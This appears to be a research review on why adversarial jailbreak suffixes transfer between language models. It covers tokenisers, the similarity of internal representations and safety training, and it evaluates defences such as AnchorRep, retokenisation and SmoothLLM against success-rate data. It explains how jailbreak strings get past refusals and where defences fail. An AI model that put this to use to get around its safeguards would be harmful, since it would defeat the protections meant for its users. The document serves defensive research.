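log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁s + β₂Δ + β₃δ + further terms

The additional terms are the product of each pair of quantities, and adjustments for some requests being easier targets and some strings being stronger in general. Each quantity is measured in standard deviations, so the coefficients are comparable within a model.

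| Model | Alignment | Push | Sideways shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |

All of these coefficients are statistically significant except Llama 3.2's (−0.18). For Qwen, a push one standard deviation above average multiplies the odds of success by about 21 (e^3.05), which raises the probability from 3% to 39% when everything else is at its average.

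Of the three, only the push has a large and consistent effect. The sideways shift is associated with more success in all four models when it is the only predictor, but its sign reverses for Vicuna and Llama 2 once the regression includes the push. Alignment by itself has a significant effect only for Vicuna.

How well a string works on a new request depends little on how similar that request is to the one the string was made for. Similarity alone explains at most 4.8% of the variation, and adding it to the full regression raises the share explained by less than two percentage points in every model. A successful string therefore seems to act on refusal in general.

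These results are better at describing how strings succeed than at explaining why. Researchers can calculate the push only by running the string on the model, and a string that stops the model from refusing will almost inevitably have moved the model's activations away from refusal by the last token. Still, the tokeniser is constant within each model, so a change of tokeniser cannot explain any of the differences in success among those 990,000 pairs.

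### Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5

Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between two of the models, and strings transferred more often from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 than in the other direction. They show this in a chart without giving rates. Their regression for each direction covers 9,900 pairs, which suggests about 100 strings per direction. Successes from Qwen to Llama were so rare that no effect in that regression was significant.

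This asymmetry can serve as a test of the tokeniser explanation, because the two tokenisers split adversarial strings almost identically. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), 99% to 100% of the tokens in Qwen's split of these strings also appear in Llama 3's. The reverse figure must be nearly as high, since both splits add up to the same text. If the tokens barely change in either direction, the change cannot make transfer much harder in one direction than in the other.

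The argument is an inference, because Ball and colleagues did not compare token splits. The consistency figures are for strings from a different search method, and the paper identifies the tokenisers only as "Llama3" and "Qwen". The figures probably apply to Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, since developers tend to keep the same tokeniser between minor versions, but confirming this would require comparing the tokeniser files.

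Two explanations remain, and both could be true. Qwen may be an easier target, as strings made on Qwen also worked for other requests on Qwen far more often than strings made on Llama did on Llama. Alternatively, a search on a strongly resistant model may succeed only if it finds stronger strings. Ball and colleagues note only that strings transferred better from the more aligned model to the less aligned one, which fits either explanation. Du and colleagues' results suggest that the strings themselves play some role, because those from a Llama 3 model beat those from a Qwen 2.5 model on six of seven other targets.

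*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports a result that may instead be due to the tokeniser. Its suffixes are designed to make a model reason at unnecessary length. Those made on a Qwen model lengthened DeepSeek-R1's output by 260 tokens, while those made on a Llama model did not lengthen it. The paper suggests that this is because R1 shares Qwen's tokeniser, but it does not test the idea.

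DeepSeek built the full-size R1 on its V3 model, so R1 has DeepSeek's own vocabulary. If that was the target, the premise that it shares Qwen's tokeniser is doubtful. The Qwen suffixes also did better on OpenAI's o3-mini, which has neither tokeniser, adding 596 tokens against 245, so they may just have been stronger.

### Similar internal representations

Two models may respond alike to a string because they represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each of 10,000 ordinary requests, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. They then compared the models' lists using the Jaccard index, which is also used to measure the overlap of two vocabularies.

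In one study, every model received 10,329 adversarial inputs, made by applying 33 kinds of attack to 313 harmful requests. The more strongly an input worked on one model, the more likely it was to work on a similar one. No pair of models with very similar representations showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Many of the attacks were readable text, such as role-play, so the result may not hold as well for nonsense strings.

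Models in the same family usually share a tokeniser as well as similar representations, so this correlation alone cannot separate their effects. Angell and colleagues trained models on the harmless answers of a model from another family. The trained models became more similar to that model, and attacks transferred between them more often. This training does not change either model's vocabulary, so the tokeniser cannot explain the increase.

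*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a less consistent relationship between similarity and transfer. Within families of models, the two had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that they put the pairs of models in exactly the same order. That figure excludes Hermes-2 because its strings worked on its relatives much more often than theirs worked on it. With Hermes-2 included, the correlation was 0.78, which is still strong. Between families it was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have slightly less transfer. If similarity were the general cause of transfer, the correlation should be positive there too.

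### AnchorRep, a defence based on representations

The link between similarity and transfer within families led Wertheizer and colleagues to build AnchorRep, a defence that trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from another model, the anchor, whose weights stay fixed. If transfer depends on shared representations, separating them should reduce it. The measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Gupta and colleagues also used:

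CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √(tr(K₁K₁) × tr(K₂K₂))

Each K is a table showing how similar one model's representations of each pair of requests are, after centring. The expression tr(K₁K₂) multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds the results. CKA is 1 when the tables have the same pattern and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

The training adjusts a small adapter to lower CKA at a layer halfway through the model. The training objective also moves the representations of harmful requests towards a refusal direction, and keeps the model's representations and predictions for ordinary text close to those of the original model. The training data consist of 30 harmful requests, 500 harmless texts and 200 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and include no adversarial strings.

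Wertheizer and colleagues tested five models with about 2,000 attacks each, using strings from 20 source models. The table shows success rates after people had checked the judge's verdicts. About 5% of the attacks used strings made on the target itself, and the rest were transfers.

| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.0% | 1.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 0.4% |
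| Phi-3 14B | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Only Mistral had much transfer to remove. The paper's figures are also inconsistent in places, as its main results give 1.1% for the defended Llama 3. On a separate set of requests, Mistral's rate fell from 11.8% to 2.0%, while Qwen's rose from 5.4% to 6.4%.

The defence had moderate drawbacks. Training took 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by at most 1.5 points. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the models refused changed by between −7.7 and +6.2 percentage points. On another test of the same kind, Vicuna's refusal rate rose by 12.8 points. Strings made directly on the defended Mistral worked 40% of the time, down from 76%, so an attacker with access to the defended weights can still succeed.

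The reduction on Mistral is real, but an experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the explanation. Wertheizer and colleagues varied only the weight that training gives to lowering CKA.

| Weight on lowering CKA | Transfer | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | +32.4 points |
| 0.18 | 0.0% | +76.4 points |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
| 1.4 | 0.5% | +49.0 points |

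Transfer disappeared even when the weight on separating the defended model's representations from the anchor's was zero, so the rest of the training, which includes the pull towards refusal, was enough to stop it. The separation seems to have limited needless refusals, and only at the right strength. These results do not support Wertheizer and colleagues' claim that the separation is the core security mechanism. They fit better with Ball and colleagues' account, in which a string succeeds by moving the model away from refusal.

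### Transfer rates grouped by tokeniser

The AnchorRep paper's most useful evidence on tokenisers is a table of transfer between 19 undefended models, with 100 requests for each pair. Wertheizer and colleagues do not say which models share a tokeniser. But a fine-tuned model normally keeps its base model's tokeniser, apart from special tokens, so it is reasonable to group the models by origin. Seven come from Mistral-7B and three from Llama 2. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* confirms that the Mistral and Llama 2 vocabularies differ, although a version of Mistral's contains 76% of Llama 2's tokens.

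The next table averages the rates for each of those ten targets, leaving out strings made on the target itself. Comparing sources on the same target matters because targets differ so much. Whichever source the strings came from, NeuralChat gave harmful answers to 60–82% of requests and Llama 3 to at most 1%.

| Target | Sources with the same tokeniser | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.8% | 27.3% |
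| Zephyr | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| Starling | 54.3% | 44.4% |
| Hermes-2 | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| OpenChat | 49.3% | 41.6% |
| NeuralChat | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Solar | 21.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Orca 2 | 24.5% | 25.6% |
| Average | 33.5% | 31.2% |

Sources with the same tokeniser as the target did better on six targets and worse on four, with an average advantage of 2.3 percentage points. Excluding the pair Starling and OpenChat, whose internal representations are almost identical, reduces the advantage to 1.3 points. Even this may overstate the tokeniser's effect, because the models here that share a tokeniser also share a base model, which could help transfer by itself.

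A partly shared vocabulary made no clear difference either. On the seven Mistral-based targets, strings from Llama 2 averaged 45%, but strings from Vicuna and Orca 2, which use the same tokeniser, averaged 38%. Strings from the remaining sources, whose vocabularies are mostly less like Mistral's, also averaged 38%.

The table also omits the targets' rates without a string. NeuralChat's rates are so similar across sources that it may have answered many of the requests anyway. Such a baseline cancels out when one column is subtracted from the other, so the average advantage is still small in percentage points, but the baseline would distort a ratio of the two columns. If a target's rate were 30% without a string, 34% with strings from one group and 32% with strings from another, the first group's strings would have raised it twice as much.

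### Training data and safety training

Two models can resemble each other because their developers trained them on much the same text. Wertheizer and colleagues cite research that links shared training data to both similar representations and transfer. They also found that Phi-2 and Baichuan 2, which do not descend from Llama, were about as similar to the Llama models as the Llama models were to one another, with CKA of 0.92 to 0.93. Training on much of the same web text could explain this similarity, but outsiders can seldom check because developers rarely publish their training data.

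Similarity of this kind did not guarantee transfer. Phi-2 gave no harmful answers to strings from any model, including itself. Gupta and colleagues' soft prompts also mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, although some pairs had high CKA.

Shared data could also make the tokeniser look more important than it is. Developers who train on similar text are likely to build their vocabularies from similar text too. Their vocabularies would then overlap more, and strings would transfer more often between their models, even if the overlap had no effect on transfer.

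Training one model on another's answers links the two more directly, and the evidence that this affects transfer is better because Angell and colleagues deliberately varied this training. Their results support Zou and colleagues' suggestion that strings made on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

Safety training clearly matters, since Saferpaca and Llama 2's chat model responded differently to the same tokens. But the training method alone doesn't reliably predict a model's resistance. In Meade and colleagues' tests, the resistant models had gone through preference optimisation and the others had not. Qwen 2.5 had also gone through it, yet was the most susceptible of the four models in Ball and colleagues' study, which included Vicuna, a model trained only on example answers. Preference optimisation can reward many things besides refusing, so the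 training examples and their number probably matter more than the method.

### Over-fitting to the source

A search tests its strings only on the source model, so it may exploit peculiarities that no other model shares. Angell and colleagues cite research that attributes failed transfer to this dependence on the source model.

The direct evidence on over-fitting is mixed. Wertheizer and colleagues tested 15 strings on Mistral with requests the strings were not made for. The strings that had fitted their original request most closely did worse on the new ones, which looks like over-fitting. However, the strings came from five source models, and measures of fit are not comparable between models. Among strings made on Mistral, those from longer searches did slightly better on new requests, the opposite of what over-fitting predicts.

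Both experiments concern transfer between requests, and a string that transfers between requests could still be over-fitted to its source model. Angell and colleagues found that stronger attacks transfer better between similar models, which also counts against a simple version of the over-fitting explanation. Over-fitting to the source is plausible, but the case for it is weaker than for safety training or for learning from another model's answers.

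### How the tokeniser could combine with these causes

Over-fitting is the explanation most likely to interact with the tokeniser. For the same two models, a difference in vocabulary could stop a string from transferring if it depends on its exact tokens, but have no effect on one that works through readable words.

The push away from refusal is also compatible with the tokeniser explanation, because a model computes its activations after the tokeniser has split the text. A different split could weaken the push, and the regression would capture the weaker push but not its cause. Ball and colleagues did not measure how the push changes when a string is split differently.

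Their coefficients suggest where such a change would matter. If a different split lowered a string's push by one standard deviation, from one above average to average, and everything else was at its average, the probability of success would fall from 39% to 3% on Qwen 2.5 and from 0.4% to 0.1% on Llama 3.2. No ordinary test would detect the second drop. The comparison is only rough, because a standard deviation is not the same amount of push in the two models. The tokeniser should matter most for targets that a string can only just overcome, and least for those that resist nearly every string or refuse almost no requests.

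## Defences that change how input is cut

If an adversarial string depends on its exact tokens, changing those tokens before the model reads them should weaken it. An ordinary request should survive the same treatment, because instruction-tuned models can usually read English in unfamiliar tokens. Two defences from 2023 rely on this difference and, unlike AnchorRep, leave the model's weights unchanged. One splits the same text into different tokens, and the other changes some of its characters. The table shows both applied to "lowest", using the tokeniser that learned five merges from corpus A.

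| Treatment | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | lowest | low + est_ |
| Skip the merge e + s | lowest | low + e + s + t + _ |
| Change one character | lowist | low + i + s + t + _ |

Both treatments break up `est_`, but only retokenisation leaves the text unchanged, so it is the better guide to what happens when a string is used on a model with a different tokeniser.

### Random retokenisation

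*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested retokenisation on suffixes optimised jointly on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B with Zou and colleagues' method. It used BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some merges each time it encodes a text. The share skipped can range from none, which gives the canonical split, to all, which leaves single characters and bytes. Because the splits vary at random, the results are averages of four runs.

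BPE-dropout can move token boundaries as well as add them. After ten merges on corpus A, "nest" is split into n + est_. If the tokeniser skips the merge e + s, the later merge n + e can apply, and the word becomes ne + s + t + _. BPE-dropout therefore resembles a change of tokeniser more closely than does a method that only divides existing tokens.

The defence worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco when it skipped 40% of merges. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers at that setting.

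| Model | Suffix, normal tokens | Suffix, retokenised | No suffix, normal tokens | No suffix, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Retokenising leaves the text and the weights unchanged, so it is close to a direct test of whether a suffix depends on its exact tokens. On Vicuna, the suffix added 73 percentage points with normal tokens and 41 with retokenised ones. On Guanaco, it added 64 and 19. The exact tokens therefore mattered a good deal, but more than half of the effect on Vicuna remained without them.

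The test is still not quite the same as transfer, because BPE-dropout retokenises the request along with the suffix and gives the model non-canonical splits.

Jain and colleagues included Falcon because it has a different vocabulary. Falcon answered 70% of requests with the adversarial suffix and 78% without any suffix. Because it refuses so few requests to begin with, one can't tell from its results whether the change of vocabulary weakened the string.

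Retokenisation made ordinary answers somewhat worse. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, Vicuna fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco from 53.2% to 48.9%. Retokenised text also uses more tokens, which leaves less room for the rest of the conversation.

Vicuna also answered 11% of harmful requests that had no suffix, up from 6%. Jain and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches a model to refuse requests in their usual tokens, and that this carries over imperfectly when the text is split differently. The evidence for this is weak at this setting, because Guanaco's rate rose by only two percentage points and Falcon's fell.

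Changing the text itself had a much larger effect. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt first, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, about the same as without a suffix. A paraphrase usually drops the nonsense suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10 to 15%.

### Later tests of retokenisation

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defences on six open models. One test used unsafe requests without adversarial strings to see how the defences affect a model's normal refusals. The table shows the share of these requests that each model accepted, including results for SmoothLLM, the main defence based on character changes.

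| Model | No defence | Retokenisation | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 33.2% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 31.5% | 18.6% | 28.1% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 15.0% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

Retokenisation made four of the six models accept more unsafe requests, and on Llama 3.1 the acceptance rate more than doubled. This is better evidence than the 2023 results for the suggestion that refusals depend partly on familiar tokens. But acceptance fell on Mistral and Phi, so the effect depends on the model.

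Zhang and colleagues also list retokenisation among the defences that often made models refuse safe requests, and report substantially lower accuracy in subjects such as health and law. Retokenisation seems to make models more likely both to refuse safe requests and to comply with harmful ones.

Retokenisation seems to work better on smaller models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) includes tests of six chat models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack. Retokenisation reduced the rate of harmful answers in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and input type. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the average rate fell from 43% to 18%.

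Most of these attacks use readable text, which should not depend on exact tokens, so the defence may instead have worked because small models had trouble following retokenised requests. That would prevent harmful answers, but it would also leave the models of little use for ordinary requests.

### Random character changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed the character-based defence in *SmoothLLM*. It makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each one, by inserting characters, replacing scattered ones or replacing an unbroken stretch. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are harmful, the defence returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the harmless ones.

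The defence can be applied without knowing where a suffix begins, or whether there is one. The prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Replacing 10% of such a prompt changes 16 characters, on average about nine of them in the suffix.

The next table gives attack success rates with only two copies and 10% of characters changed.

| Model | No defence | Inserted characters | Scattered replacements | Replaced stretch |
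|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

With scattered replacements and more than six copies, both models' rates fell below 1%.

The paper also claims that a single round of changes to 10% of the suffix brings the rate below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the table. With two copies, an attack counts as successful only if both answers are harmful, so at least 13.9% of Vicuna's individual answers must have counted as harmful. The judge may explain part of the gap. Robey and colleagues found that a model given a heavily altered prompt often replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words, and that some judges count this reply as a success for the attacker. SmoothLLM alters the request as well as the suffix, which makes such replies more likely than if it altered only the suffix.

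Voting helps only if most altered copies are safe. Let α be the probability that one copy gives a harmless answer. With N copies, the probability that the defence succeeds is

DSP = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. At α = 0.4 it succeeds only 37% of the time, slightly worse than a single altered copy.

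To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B and found a gradual decline instead. For scattered replacements on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

attack success rate ≈ 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This gives about 30% with no changes and 4% after six, and it never falls below 1.3%. Their revised guarantee allows a small probability ε that a string survives k or more changes. In their example, with k = 6 and ε = 5%, ten copies are typically enough for the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time.

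That guarantee is more realistic, but its weakness is that Kumarappan and Mehrotra define ε for each string yet estimate it from an average over many. If 5% of strings survived every change and the rest survived none, the average would still be 5%, but extra copies would not help against the strings that survive.

### The cost of voting and its later record

SmoothLLM takes a lot of compute because the model has to answer every copy, and it lowers accuracy. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Robey and colleagues also tried a version that uses the altered copies only for the vote and answers the original prompt if the vote shows no harm. This version lost no accuracy on a test of following instructions.

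*SecurityLingua* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM caused a larger loss for GPT-4, whose score on a set of benchmarks fell from 69.7% to 58.0%. SmoothLLM also rejected about 4% of queries and used 4,260 additional tokens. The paper proposes a competing defence, so these figures may not show SmoothLLM at its best settings. However, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also found the trade-off between safety and ordinary performance unfavourable, and replaced random character changes with rewrites that preserve meaning.

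How well SmoothLLM protects a model varies greatly with the attack. *SoK* (2026) tested it on Llama 3.1 8B against nine attacks, whose success rates ranged from 0% to 60% and averaged 20%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) points out that SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only compact, fragile suffixes, not fluent text that works through its meaning. In one of the paper's case studies, SmoothLLM's character changes raised the attack success rate.

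We can learn little about tokenisers from this, because changing a character alters the text as well as the tokens. A string that moves to another model normally keeps all its characters, so it could be fragile in the way SmoothLLM exploits and still transfer easily between vocabularies.

### Training on random splits

Developers could train the model on many splits of the same text instead of retokenising input when the model is in use. Jain and colleagues suggested doing this with BPE-dropout during fine-tuning, so that models would learn to refuse harmful requests however the text is split. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, from April 2026, tests the broader idea on question answering.

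The study starts from an existing method, StochasTok, which repeatedly picks a token and replaces it with two smaller ones. This method can't produce every split. For example, if a vocabulary contains "revolution", "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", StochasTok can't split "revolution" into re + vol + ution, because the first replacement would need one of the missing tokens. StochasTok also produces some splits more often than others.

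The researchers therefore added three methods that sample more evenly:

- StochasTok-uni decides how many times to split each token, then chooses evenly among the possible ways.
- Uniform-k chooses evenly among splits of the whole text that differ from the canonical one by a set amount, and can move the original boundaries.
- Uniform chooses evenly among all possible splits.

A 1-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on questions about spelling, such as which word contains the most of a given letter. The table compares its accuracy on canonical splits and evenly sampled random splits. The first three random methods made one extra split per token on average.

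| Splits used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on canonical splits | Accuracy on random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| StochasTok-uni | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Uniform-k | 94.8% | 97.6% |
| Uniform | 92.8% | 98.8% |

Random splits removed almost all of the loss and barely affected normal accuracy. Results on spelling questions probably overstate the method's benefit, because finer splits expose individual letters. This may be why three of the models did better on random splits than on canonical ones.

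The study also searched for the most damaging split of each question. Accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1% for the model fine-tuned on canonical splits, but only to 69.6% for a model fine-tuned with Uniform-k.

An approach that needs less computation keeps the weights fixed and puts ten solved examples in the prompt. When the examples were split canonically, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83.8% on spelling questions split the same way and 72.3% on questions split at random. Splitting the examples at random instead raised these scores to 86.4% and 80.7%. Gains on general-knowledge tests were smaller.

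Random splits during pre-training, the first and longest stage, did clearer harm. The researchers trained models with 50 million parameters from scratch. The table includes the models' perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, and their accuracy on ARC-Easy (a school science test) and TokSuite (the altered questions from Altıntaş and colleagues).

| Measure | Text in the test | Trained on canonical splits | Trained on random splits |
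|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | Canonical | 29.8 | 53.1 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | Random | 474.7 | 30.3 |
| ARC-Easy | Canonical | 37.8% | 33.0% |
| ARC-Easy | Random | 27.2% | 31.2% |
| TokSuite | Canonical | 37.5% | 36.2% |
| TokSuite | Random | 29.7% | 35.4% |

Perplexity on canonical text rises partly because a model that learns to predict several splits of a word has to divide its probability among them. The study recommends varying only how the input is split during later fine-tuning and keeping the answers in canonical tokens. The claim in its abstract that random splits preserve accuracy fits the fine-tuning results but not the perplexity results.

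The paper also derives an upper limit on how much a change of split can alter the output of a simplified one-layer model:

γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d − 1))² · C₁C₂ · √k.

Here W is the embedding table, d is the length of an embedding, C₁ and C₂ depend on the other weights, and k is the number of changed tokens. Quadrupling k would therefore double the limit. The proof assumes that tokens change in place, but splitting one token into two also shifts every later token by one position, which can change far more than k positions.

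This study did not test refusals or adversarial suffixes, so the value of its method as a safety measure is conjecture. Fine-tuning models on refusals of randomly split requests might fix the problem that Zhang and colleagues observed. But if models came to respond the same way however a text is split, retokenisation would no longer weaken adversarial strings, and differences between tokenisers would hinder transfer less.

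### Why re-encoding isn't enough

A simpler precaution is to accept input only as text and then encode it, which replaces any non-canonical split with the canonical one. This blocks attacks that need a non-canonical split, including the search that reduced accuracy to 6.1%. It has no effect on ordinary requests, whose tokens are already canonical.

Encoding the text again does nothing against a string that already works as text, because it returns the same tokens that made the string work. Transferred strings are of this kind, because they reach the target as text. The precaution is still worthwhile, but against a different threat. It also depends on who runs the model, since anyone who runs an open model can choose which token IDs to give it.

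### Secret and unusual tokenisers

Indirect evidence suggests that keeping a tokeniser secret may do little to protect a model from strings made on other models, though none of these studies tests this directly. Strings made on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on GPT-3.5 despite its very different vocabulary. In Wertheizer and colleagues' results, source models that shared the target's tokeniser did only slightly better than others.

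Keeping a vocabulary secret adds little protection beyond that of using a different one. Secrecy stops outsiders from calculating how a string will be split, but they can still send the string and read the answer. Jain and colleagues note that systems such as Apple's Face ID owe much of their security to secret parameters. Extending that argument to the tokeniser is speculative. It is stronger for a model's weights, because an outsider needs them to calculate gradients on the model itself.

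An unusual tokeniser could stop some strings, particularly those that depend on exact tokens. This protection would be accidental, and the developer could not assume that it covered the next string. Keeping the tokeniser secret also makes it harder for outside evaluators to interpret why a string failed.

### Would byte-level models make strings more portable?

Models that read single bytes, like ByT5, would remove the mismatch between vocabularies, because they would all receive a given text as the same sequence of bytes, apart from special tokens and any Unicode normalisation. Byte-level BPE does not remove the mismatch, because its learned merges still differ between models.

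A modest increase in transfer between byte-only models seems plausible, mainly for adversarial strings that depend on exact tokens. Transfer wouldn't necessarily become much more common, because strings frequently fail between models that already share a tokeniser, and two byte-only models could still differ in their weights and safety training. Zheng and colleagues mention the growing interest in byte-level models but test only models with sub-word tokens, and none of the transfer experiments includes a byte-only chat model.

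The defences would change more predictably. Retokenisation would be impossible, because a byte-only vocabulary allows only one split of any text. Character changes would remain possible but might do less damage. When "lowest" becomes "lowist", tokeniser A replaces est_ with four other tokens, whereas only one byte in six changes in a byte-only model's input. ByT5's model also lost less accuracy from English spelling mistakes than any other in Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison. If adversarial strings were equally tolerant of small changes on such models, SmoothLLM would need to alter more characters, which would disrupt ordinary requests more.
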